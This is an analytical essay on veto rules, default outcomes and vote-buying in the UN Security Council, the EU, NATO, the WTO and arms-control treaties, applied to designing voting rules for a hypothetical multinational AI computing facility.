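The Charter does not define a procedural matter. In 1945 the four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference declared that the veto also applied to deciding whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto the finding that a matter was procedural and then veto the matter itself. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls this the "double veto". In September 1950 the Republic of China, which then held China's seat, tried to use the double veto to block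 an invitation to the Communist government in Beijing. The Council's president, Gladwyn Jebb of Britain, ruled that the invitation was procedural, and the ruling stood. A computing facility would need someone with similar authority, as Intelsat's chairman had.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions about settling disputes peacefully (Chapter VI of the Charter, and a clause on regional arrangements). This duty does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. A permanent member may therefore have to abstain from a vote on mediation but can still veto any measure that would compel it to do something.

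Members have largely stopped observing even this limited duty. Security Council Report cites research that found eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and sixteen failures between 1952 and 1990. Argentina abstained in 1960, citing the article, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft that denied the validity of the planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member objected to its taking part in the vote. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes. Members can also disagree about what counts as a "dispute" and who is party to it. Interested parties would be easier to identify in a computing facility, because every run has an applicant, but someone other than the partners would still have to enforce the rule.

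### The case for the veto, and the case against

The main argument for the veto is that without it there would have been no United Nations. The League of Nations, its predecessor, let any member of its council block action, and the United States never joined. In 1945 the great powers wanted to reserve the power to block for themselves. They argued that nobody could expect them to accept a duty to keep the peace, possibly with their own armies, because of a decision they had opposed. When smaller states resisted, the American senator Tom Connally told them that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and he tore up his own copy.

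This is good evidence that the great powers would have refused to join without a veto. It's harder to show that the veto has kept them in. No permanent member has left in eighty years, but a state that left would lose more than its vote on the Council. Another argument for the veto is that it keeps the Council from ordering states into a war with a permanent member. Russia also defends the veto as a right that pushes members to compromise.

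Critics object that the Security Council's five permanent members use the veto to protect themselves and their allies, including from the consequences of their own wars. The veto also contradicts the principle that states are equal, and it preserves the ranking of states from 1945. Amending the Charter requires every permanent member to ratify the change, so none of them can lose its veto without its consent. If the founders of a shared computing facility gave two members a veto that also covered amendments, a later majority could not remove it, even if it proved to be a mistake.

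The recorded votes also understate the harm, because sponsors often drop or weaken a draft when they expect a veto. Security Council Report calls this the "pocket veto" and says such threats helped prevent meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Nobody has a reliable count of these threats. In a computing facility, developers might likewise never submit runs they expected B to block, and the partners would not know how many useful runs they had lost.

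### Who has used it

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, on a draft resolution about withdrawing foreign troops from Lebanon and Syria, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*. The table uses data from the *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which covers vetoes up to 7 April 2026. It leaves out two vetoes cast in private meetings on choosing a secretary-general.

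| Permanent member | Vetoes | On applications to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Russia and China vetoed another draft in September, and Russia alone vetoed one in October. Those votes bring Russia's total to at least 158 vetoes and China's to at least 23.

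Most vetoes fall into a few groups. In the UN's first decades, the Soviet Union vetoed the admission of countries it expected to side with the West. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has used the veto most often to shield Israel. Between 1974 and 1981, the United States, Britain and France jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia, where they had strong economic ties. Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them with China. France and Britain last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in vetoing a draft that criticized the US invasion of Panama.

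Vetoes defeated only ten drafts in the 1990s, but the numbers then rose again. Security Council Report counts seven defeated drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. In 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which had eleven votes in favour and two abstentions (Reuters, *China and Russia veto U.N. resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*, 2026). The two drafts defeated in September and October also had eleven votes each, two more than they needed.

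### What the debate rule of 2022 has changed

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The Assembly invites the Council to send a report beforehand and lets the vetoing member speak early. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule. France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored it two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when doing so was an indirect way to criticise Russia.

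The rule does not oblige a state to explain its veto, but every vetoing state has chosen to speak at these debates. The Assembly had held thirteen of them by the end of 2025. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft on aid deliveries into Syria, and the Council then agreed to let the deliveries continue. Denmark credited pressure from the elected members for the agreement. This one case is hopeful, but it could equally support Russia's claim that a veto produces compromise.

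Security Council Report concludes that the debates have made the veto more transparent but have not reduced its use. The jump in 2024 fits that view, although the wars in Gaza and Ukraine also gave members more to disagree about. The Assembly cannot reverse a veto. As Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) points out, the rule guarantees a debate but does not change the result. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" procedure, nine Council members can refer a blocked matter to the Assembly, and this referral cannot be vetoed, but the Assembly can only recommend action.

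Under a code of conduct from 2015, 130 states have also promised not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end mass atrocities. France and Britain are the only permanent members among them, and both had stopped using the veto long before.

In a shared computing facility, a debate after every veto would help more when a partner blocks a run from starting, since the run can wait two weeks while the partner defends its reasons. The debate would be nearly useless after a partner vetoes an emergency stop.

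### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control, and it wanted an exception to the veto in return. In January the General Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Council's members and Canada. In March a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The plan relied on early warning, because a government that seized a plant would reveal its intentions well before it had a weapon, and other states could respond.

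President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch insisted on adding penalties. He told the commission on 14 June 1946 that a violator must face swift and certain punishment and that no state should be able to veto it. He asked for this exception to the veto only in atomic matters. His list of offences included making a bomb, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. An unapproved training run under a shared AI treaty would be close to the last of these.

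The Americans feared that the Soviet Union would sign the treaty, build a bomb in secret and then veto any response. By then the United States would have given up its own weapons. Baruch therefore wanted control and punishment in place before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy all of them within three months after the ban took effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Gromyko rejected the American plan outright in July, the month the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

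The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in a United Nations where the West had a majority. It feared that, without a veto, the majority could send inspectors across its territory, control part of its industry and find it guilty of violations. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. The Soviet government was also working on its own bomb, so it might have refused any plan that stopped that work, whatever the voting rule.

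The gap narrowed in December, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no state could veto the daily work of inspectors, though he kept the veto over punishment. At the end of the month the commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its report then went to the Security Council, where the veto it proposed to limit still applied. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

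In his memoir *Present at the Creation* (1969), Acheson argued that Baruch's penalties were a mistake because they added nothing to the treaty and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. Punishing a great power would have meant war, and no voting rule could make the other states willing to fight it. That objection is weaker for a shared computing facility, where the partners need only switch off machines, although they would still have to reach those on A's territory.

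### A veto protects the default

Each side in 1946 wanted to control what would happen if the other stopped cooperating. If the American plan had broken down halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs. The Soviet plan would have removed the bombs early, and a later deadlock over punishment would have left a violator unpunished.

A veto holder can always keep the default by voting no, so a vote can't leave it worse off than the default. B can therefore protect everyone by vetoing A's dangerous run before it starts. Once the run is under way, however, the default is that it continues, and A can veto a proposal to stop it.

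The effect of a veto depends on whether a measure continues or expires by default. The Council's sanctions on Iran, restored in 2025 through a "snapback" procedure, stay in force until the Council lifts them, but the panel of experts that monitors them needs a new mandate to continue. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the panel's extension (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*). They could not end the sanctions themselves, because the United States, Britain or France could veto a resolution to lift them. In 1993, when the Council had open-ended sanctions on Iraq, the legal scholar David Caron called this power to keep an existing measure in place a "reverse veto".

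The UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco and an independence movement both claim, needed renewal by 31 October. An American draft resolution would have closed the mission in April 2027, set up a political mission and backed Moroccan sovereignty. Eleven Council members supported the draft, but Russia vetoed it, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). Russia's own draft would have extended the mission for a year but received only three votes, according to Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). The mission's mandate expired the next day. Russia had wanted to keep the mission, but its veto helped end it six months earlier than the American draft would have.

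Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* attributes the end of the mission to the veto. The expiry date mattered just as much, because without one the same two votes would have left the mission running. The Assembly held its required debate on 10 November, ten days after the mandate ended (No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, *La Asamblea General de la ONU debate el veto ruso*, 2026).

### The four requests

Suppose A and B are permanent members of the model facility, each partner has one vote, and a decision needs three votes in favor and no vote against from A or B. In the last row, B makes the two lone objections instead of D.

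| Rule | Host's dangerous run | Bargaining objection | Lone warning | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | refused | approved | held back | stopped |
| A and B have vetoes, D objects alone | refused | approved | approved | not stopped |
| A and B have vetoes, B objects alone | refused | refused | held back | not stopped |

A has only its own vote for the dangerous run, so the run would fail even without a veto. B's veto matters if A wins over C and D, perhaps by offering machine time. A would then have the three votes it needs, but B could still block the run. For a partner that fears A more than the others do, this is the strongest reason to want a permanent seat.

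Under this rule, a single member's warning can block a run only if that member is A or B. D's correct warning loses by four votes to one, while B could block a harmless run until the others paid it. Giving only the permanent members a veto would be reasonable if they were much better at detecting danger, but they would get their seats because the others needed their money, chips or territory. On the Banzhaf index, A and B would each have 41 per cent of the voting power and D would have 6 per cent, down from 17 per cent under the adapted Intelsat rule.

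In the emergency, B, C, D and E have four votes to stop the run, one more than they need, but A's veto defeats them. A rule copied from Article 27 would not make A abstain, because the Charter's duty to abstain does not apply to coercive measures such as an order to stop. Barring A from the vote would let the other four stop the run. But if B were A's ally, B could veto the order instead, so the partners would have to remove both A's and B's vetoes over stop orders.

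A would probably object as Gromyko did, fearing that a hostile majority would stop its harmless runs to hold it back. This could happen, because the partners are rivals and a stop would need only three votes. But the others could return the machine time A lost to a wrongful stop, while they may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous run that A kept going.

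## When can a partner sell its consent?

A partner can sell its consent when the others need its vote and lose more by waiting than it does. Economists have modelled how much it can charge. Governments have paid for votes at the Security Council, in the European Union and in NATO, including votes that carried no veto.

### The price of a vote

Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) models a group dividing a fixed gain, which here could be the profit and machine time from a new run. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. The others vote on it without amending it, and if it fails, a new round begins. A discount factor measures the members' patience. At a factor of 0.9, a gain that arrives one round late is worth nine-tenths of the same gain today.

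Suppose the five partners have one vote each and a discount factor of 0.9. Before a proposer is chosen at random, each can expect a fifth of the gain on average. A partner that votes no can therefore expect 0.2 of the gain in the next round, worth 0.18 today, so it will accept any offer of 0.18 or more. If a run needs three votes, the proposer gives 0.18 to each of two others and keeps 0.64. Under unanimity, it gives 0.18 to each of the other four and keeps 0.28.

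Each vote costs the same under both rules, so unanimity gives nobody a windfall as long as everyone is equally patient. The result changes if D is more patient than the others. In the last column of the table, D has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other four still have 0.9.

| Votes needed | Proposer pays the others | Proposer keeps | D's average share, all equally patient | D's average share, D more patient |
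|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 20% | 18.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 20% | 18.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 20% | 71% |

Under unanimity, each partner's average share of the gain is proportional to 1 / (1 − its discount factor). This is 100 for D and 10 for each of the others, so D gets an average of 100/140 of the gain. When a run needs only three or four votes, a proposer can buy another partner's vote if D asks for more than the going price, so D gets nothing extra for being patient. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that the consent of 80 per cent is much easier to get than everyone's.

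If D's is the only vote still missing, the bargaining is between two parties. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of this in 1982. The two sides take turns to offer a division until one accepts. If the first to offer has discount factor δ1 and the other has δ2, then

share kept by the first to offer = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1 × δ2)

An applicant with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a veto holder with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9 per cent, of the surplus. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, the applicant would keep about 53 per cent.

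These results depend on strong assumptions: the gain is fixed, everyone knows how patient the others are, nobody can get anything without an agreement, and everyone gets a chance to make offers. If only A could make offers, A would keep the whole gain in either model, because a partner that refused could expect nothing better next time. The figures for five partners also assume that nobody rewards or punishes past behaviour. Baron and Ferejohn prove that without this condition, any division is possible among five members once the discount factor exceeds 0.875, and 0.9 is just above that. Morton and a co-author analysed every majority-rule laboratory experiment on their model through 2018 and found that the results broadly fit its predictions.

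For a shared AI facility, the most doubtful assumption is that the run harms nobody. A partner that fears a run will want compensation for the danger on top of its 0.18, and it may refuse any offer.

### Why idle chips weaken the applicant

AI chips lose value quickly because better ones keep replacing them. Suppose the facility's machines cost $20 billion and are worth nothing after five years, and the council meets twice a year. Leaving the machines idle from one meeting to the next wastes a tenth of their useful life, or $2 billion. That corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9 for a partner whose work depends on them. If the applicant is also racing a competitor, a model that is six months late could lose much more than a tenth of its value.

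By contrast, D loses very little by missing one meeting, or even several, if it has no large run waiting and its small jobs continue as usual.

The operator could improve the applicant's position by keeping a queue of work that the partners have already approved, so that the chips stay busy during negotiations. If this raised the applicant's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, the applicant would keep about half the gain in Rubinstein's model instead of 9 per cent. The queue would not help an applicant whose main worry was losing ground to a competitor during the delay.

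### Buying votes at the Security Council

The best statistical evidence of payment for votes comes from the Security Council's elected members. Because their terms are short, researchers can compare the aid a country receives while on the Council with what it receives before and after. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that a country's aid from the United States rises by 59 per cent when it joins the Council, and its aid from the UN by 8 per cent. The effect is larger in years of important diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more.

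The sums are small for the United States. Global Policy Forum, which monitored the UN, reported that the study covered American aid from 1946 to 2001 and that a typical developing country on the Council could expect an extra $16 million from the United States and $1 million from the UN. Aid tended to fall back after the country left the Council.

Later research found a similar pattern in lending by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Dreher and colleagues (2022) examined Council members' votes and found that the extra money went only to those that voted with the United States. This makes payment for votes a more likely explanation, although the United States may partly have been rewarding friendly countries that would have supported it anyway.

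None of these countries had a veto, but a resolution still needs some of their votes, and its sponsors can seek the cheapest ones. Likewise, if a computing facility had no vetoes, D could no longer hold up a harmless run alone, but A could still buy votes for a dangerous one. If each of the five partners had one vote, A would need two allies under a simple majority, three under a four-of-five rule and all four others under unanimity. A higher threshold makes approval for a dangerous run more expensive to buy. It also gives a holdout more power, but in the bargaining model that power increases greatly only when the fifth vote is required.

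Partners that expect to suffer from a dangerous run will charge more for their votes. If the harm would fall mainly on countries that aren't partners in the facility, the partners have less reason to charge more, and A could buy approval cheaply under any rule.

### Hungary and the European Union

EU states must agree unanimously on sanctions, tax and changes to the Union's long-term budget. Hungary's clearest sale of its consent came in December 2022. The European Commission had recommended freezing €7.5 billion of EU money for Hungary because its rule-of-law reforms fell short. At the time, Hungary was blocking €18 billion in aid for Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. EU ambassadors reduced the frozen amount to €6.3 billion and approved a €5.8 billion recovery plan, and Hungary lifted both vetoes (Tidey 2022, *Hungary agrees deal and lifts veto on €18bn EU aid package*). Hungary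 still had to complete 27 reforms before it could collect the money.

The other states had already agreed on a way to pay Ukraine without Hungary, with each taking on part of the financial responsibility, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU ambassadors reach megadeal on global minimum tax*. That made Hungary's veto over the aid less valuable, but Hungary could still block the tax. Poland then briefly held up the same package because of its own objections to the tax, as Euromaidan Press reported in *EU adopts EUR 18 bn package for Ukraine after Poland drops veto* (2022).

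It is harder to tell whether Hungary sold its consent in December 2023. On 13 December the Commission decided that Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence, which made about €10.2 billion in EU funds available to the country. The next day EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine while Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was out of the room. Diplomats told DW that the German chancellor had suggested he leave. Orbán then blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine. According to EUobserver's *Orbán could lift Ukraine-aid veto, if his EU funds unfrozen*, he said he would consider lifting that veto if the EU released the rest of Hungary's funds. He dropped the veto on 1 February 2024.

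The timing suggests a trade of €10.2 billion for one absence. European Pravda's *Orbán's Defeat or Victory for Ukraine. Why Is EU Summit Historic?* (2023) reports that sources in Brussels denied a deal, or at least an obvious one. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release of the money. In February 2026 an Advocate General, who gives the EU's highest court independent, non-binding advice, recommended annulling the decision because the Commission had released the money before the required reforms were in force. But she found the claim that the Commission had misused its powers insufficiently substantiated, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026).

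In December 2025 EU leaders agreed on a €90 billion loan to Ukraine and excused Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia from its costs. The loan required three laws. Two could pass by qualified majority, but the third, which let the EU budget guarantee the loan, needed unanimity (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, 2026, *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*). Hungary blocked the third law on 23 February 2026, despite its exemption from the costs and its agreement to the change in December. IEP@BU's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* therefore declared the end of the veto too early.

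This time Hungary wanted Russian oil to flow again through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. It also vetoed new sanctions on Russia, Euronews reported. The loan passed in April, two days after Ukraine announced that it had repaired the pipeline and soon after Orbán lost an election (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). Either event alone might have ended the veto.

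Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, has cooperated more. Hungary unblocked €6.6 billion in military aid for Ukraine in June (Zavadska, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*, 2026). In October the EU released €4.2 billion to Hungary after it adopted anti-corruption reforms (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). But in late November several other prime ministers wanted to opt out of a €45 billion loan to Ukraine (The Irish Times, *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding headache remains*, 2026).

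The other EU states have mainly got around Hungary's vetoes through opt-outs and voluntary groups, because they could replace Hungary's money. In 2025, for example, DW reported that 26 states backed a voluntary military aid plan that did not need Hungary's approval. They could not do the same for Ukraine's EU membership, which every member state has to approve.

Any way to bypass a veto lowers the price its holder can charge for consent. If the other four partners could move a harmless run to their own share of the machines, they would not need D's consent, and D could not charge for it. However, they could also use this option to ignore D's warning when it is correct, so it only suits work that could not harm D.

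Paying a holdout may also encourage it to demand more. An analyst quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Orban takes Ukraine hostage in EU blackmail* said that years of compromise had taught Orbán that extortion worked. This fits the sequence of vetoes, but we can't tell from one government's behaviour how often paid holdouts make new demands. Partners in a computing facility would have reason to worry about repeated demands, because they would vote on new runs every year.

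### Turkey and Sweden

NATO can admit a new member only if every existing member agrees. Sweden applied in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Turkey objected that Sweden restricted arms exports to Turkey and sheltered supporters of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group that Turkey and the EU both list as terrorist. Sweden lifted the export restrictions, amended its constitution and passed a stricter terrorism law.

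Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's NATO membership in January 2024, twenty months after Sweden applied. Within days, the US government approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighter aircraft and upgrades that Turkey had been seeking since 2021. Hungary ratified last, and Sweden joined in March.

Turkey had a security complaint against Sweden and also wanted aircraft that Sweden did not make. An inquiry could have found the complaint sincere without settling how much of the delay was about the aircraft. The United States, which wanted Sweden in the alliance, agreed to sell Turkey the aircraft. Similarly, D could seek payment from any partner that wanted A's run to go ahead, even if A refused to pay.

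### What a small partner would lose

Selling its consent may be the only way a small partner can get a fair deal. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, simple majority rule leaves two of the five partners with nothing from any given division. This evens out over time if proposers choose their allies at random, but A and B might always choose each other. E pays for 8 per cent of the facility, and if the others kept giving it the worst machine time, threatening to block a run might be its only way to get what it had paid for.

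A partner can also ask for more safety in return for its vote. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with built-in rules that states would have to renew together. They warn that a group of states could refuse to renew the rules until the others met its demands, but add that some people might welcome this because it could force the others to share benefits fairly or accept greater safety. If D withheld its vote until A agreed to an extra round of testing, all five partners might be better off.

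Holding out is an unreliable way to get a fair share because it rewards patience. Under unanimity, the partner that needs machine time most urgently is the least able to wait, so it gets the worst terms. According to Forethought's review, Posner and Sykes expect richer states to have higher discount factors, meaning they give more weight to future gains. If Posner and Sykes are right, giving every partner a veto may favour the rich ones in any bargaining over money. A treaty that guarantees a small partner machine time and access to finished models, and lets it go to an arbitrator if the others cheat, would protect it better.

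### Making it less profitable to object

The partners could ban trading a vote on a run for a concession on something else. Poland wanted something similar in 2022, when it asked for separate votes on the aid to Ukraine and the minimum tax. Separate votes prevent open package deals, but partners can still strike private ones. The lawsuit over Hungary's €10.2 billion shows how hard it is to prove that officials acted for an improper reason, even when the money and the political favour come a day apart. A strict ban would also rule out useful bargains, such as the compensation that persuaded Japan to give up its bid to host ITER.

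Another remedy is to fix each partner's benefits in advance, so that D cannot gain machine time by objecting. This works only for benefits that the treaty covers. Hungary, for example, blocked the €90 billion loan over an oil pipeline, even though it had already secured an exemption from the loan's costs.

D's incentives also depend on whether it benefits only if the run goes ahead. Suppose the run is worth $10 billion to the partners and D is due 12 per cent of that. Blocking the run would cost D $1.2 billion, which should discourage a bluff but would also discourage an honest warning. If D saw a 1 per cent chance of disaster and considered only its own interests, it would approve the run unless the disaster would cost it more than $120 billion. The partners could instead give D a fixed allotment of machine time whether the run started or not. D would then lose nothing by objecting, whether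 it was bluffing or giving an honest warning.

A third remedy would make the objector stop its own comparable work for as long as its objection blocked the run. If D said a certain kind of training was too dangerous for A, D could not do it either, in the shared facility or at home. In Rubinstein's model, a rule that lowered D's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 would raise the applicant's share from 9 per cent to 53 per cent. The rule would also burden an honest objector less than a dishonest one, because a partner that believes a method is dangerous should want to stop using it anyway.

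That advantage disappears when the danger is specific to A's run. D might object because A's security is poor, and would then have to halt its own well-guarded work. The partners would also have to agree on what counts as comparable and check that the objector had stopped. E might have no large runs to halt, so the rule would put no pressure on it.

B might even welcome the rule. If B were behind A in AI development, it could accept a halt to its own work in order to stop A's. It would gain still more if it had a secret data centre where its work could continue. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger with their chips. A state that had bypassed the built-in rules could refuse renewal, disabling everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

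## What should happen when the partners do not agree?

Under unanimity, D can charge for its vote on a harmless run because the run cannot start until everyone approves it. If the threshold stayed the same but the default changed, so that runs started unless everyone voted to block them, D could not stop the run alone and the others would have no reason to pay.

Suppose n partners have one vote each and every decision takes k votes. Opponents of a run that continues by default need k votes to stop it. If the run expires by default, they only have to keep its supporters below k votes, which takes

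n + 1 − k partners

| Votes needed for a decision | Partners needed to stop a run that continues by default | Partners needed to end a run that expires by default |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a simple majority of five, the default makes no difference as long as everybody votes, but it matters more as the threshold rises. This also holds at the start of a run. If all five must agree to approve a run, the host's dangerous run, the harmless run and the run D has warned about all fail to start. If all five must agree to block a run, all three go ahead. Changing the default therefore changes the result in all three cases, while lowering the approval threshold from five votes to four changes it in only two.

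### Four procedures and their defaults

States have written defaults of both kinds into treaties and resolutions.

| Procedure | Result if members do not agree | Votes needed for the opposite result | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 | none by July 2025 |
| Nuclear test ban: on-site inspection | no inspection | 30 of 51 | none |
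| World trade: panel report | report takes effect, unless a party appeals | all members present | routine |
| Resolution 2231: sanctions on Iran | sanctions return | 9 of 15, with no veto | once, in 2025 |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then has 12 hours to stop it, but only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

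The Council has 41 members, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, so the three-quarters majority needed to stop an inspection is 31 votes. If both states in the dispute sit on the Council, only the other 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or miss the meeting. If the rule instead required a three-quarters majority to approve an inspection, 31 members would have to vote for it.

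No member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had asked for missions designed for particular cases, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. In March 2026 France and other states used a milder procedure, in the same article of the convention, that gives a member ten days to explain a suspicious situation (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)*, 2026).

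The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell from the record. A favourable default evidently does not make governments willing to accuse each other formally, and it does not settle the practical details. In 2025, 51 of the 193 members still had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use.

The nuclear test ban treaty's default is less favourable to inspections. An inspection goes ahead only if it gets 30 votes on a 51-member council within 96 hours, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). That threshold is still lower than the two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes, needed for an ordinary decision of substance, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the test ban organisation.

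After the council approves an inspection, the inspectors report within 25 days, and their work continues unless 26 members vote to end it within the next 72 hours. If the two states in the dispute both sit on the council and cannot vote, 49 members remain. An inspection that began with 30 supporters could then lose six of them and still continue, because at most 25 members would vote to end it. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless 34 members object.

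Nobody has tried these rules in a real dispute, because the treaty has never come into force. It cannot do so until the United States, China and several other states ratify it.

### Why trade appeals stalled

The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides by consensus, which in trade disputes once allowed the losing country to block the ruling against it. The present rules use "negative consensus" for several steps. According to Japan's trade ministry, METI, members approve a request to set up a panel of judges, a panel's report or a request to retaliate unless everyone at the meeting objects. The country that won will not object, so approval is almost automatic.

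Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, an accused country can delay the creation of a dispute panel by one meeting but cannot prevent it. The United States therefore could not keep blocking Brazil's request for a panel on extra American duties, which, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), members considered on 24 November 2026.

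However, the loser can appeal, and members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. In a dispute about Australia's plain tobacco packaging, for example, members adopted two of the four panel reports and the losing countries appealed the other two, according to *WTO Panel Reports*, a table on WorldTradeLaw.net. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and members appoint its judges by ordinary consensus. The United States has refused to let the selection begin, and the last judge's term ended in 2020. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes a six-year blockade.

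The drafters made it almost impossible to block a panel's report, but they let any member block the appointment of appeal judges. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a court that has no judges, and the report never takes effect.

A computing facility could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a run needs a report from independent testers before each renewal, and the partners must appoint the testers unanimously. If the run continued until a report arrived, A could escape the tests by refusing every candidate. If the run expired without a report, A would have a strong reason to agree on a tester, but D could refuse every candidate to stop the run. It would be safer to appoint the testers for fixed terms by four votes of five, and to keep the old ones in office until the partners choose replacements.

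### How the sanctions on Iran returned

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed that under the Security Council's usual rules. Resolution 2231 therefore made the return of sanctions the default (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

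Any state in the deal could tell the Council that it believed another was significantly failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to, so nobody could keep the question off the agenda. If the resolution failed, the sanctions came back. Under this "snapback" procedure, the veto worked against Iran's supporters, because they were the ones who needed a resolution to pass. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member could even propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and then veto it.

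France, Germany and Britain started the procedure on 28 August 2025. Britain said they had offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious talks. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the resolution to continue relief, nine members voted against it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

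Russia and China then proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months, but the proposal failed on 26 September by the same margin, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records. The 30 days ran out at midnight GMT the next day, and UN staff have since treated the sanctions as back in force.

Russia told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." It argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). China blames the United States for leaving the deal in 2018. Iran's Foreign Ministry objects in a letter that the Europeans skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes.

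The resolution's wording mostly favours the Europeans. It encourages the parties to use the deal's procedures first but does not make this a condition of snapback. The complaining state only has to believe there has been a serious failure. The resolution also cancels the October expiry if the sanctions have already returned, so Russia's argument about the date works only if snapback never happened.

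The United States had already tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it left the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Most Council members answered that it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant.

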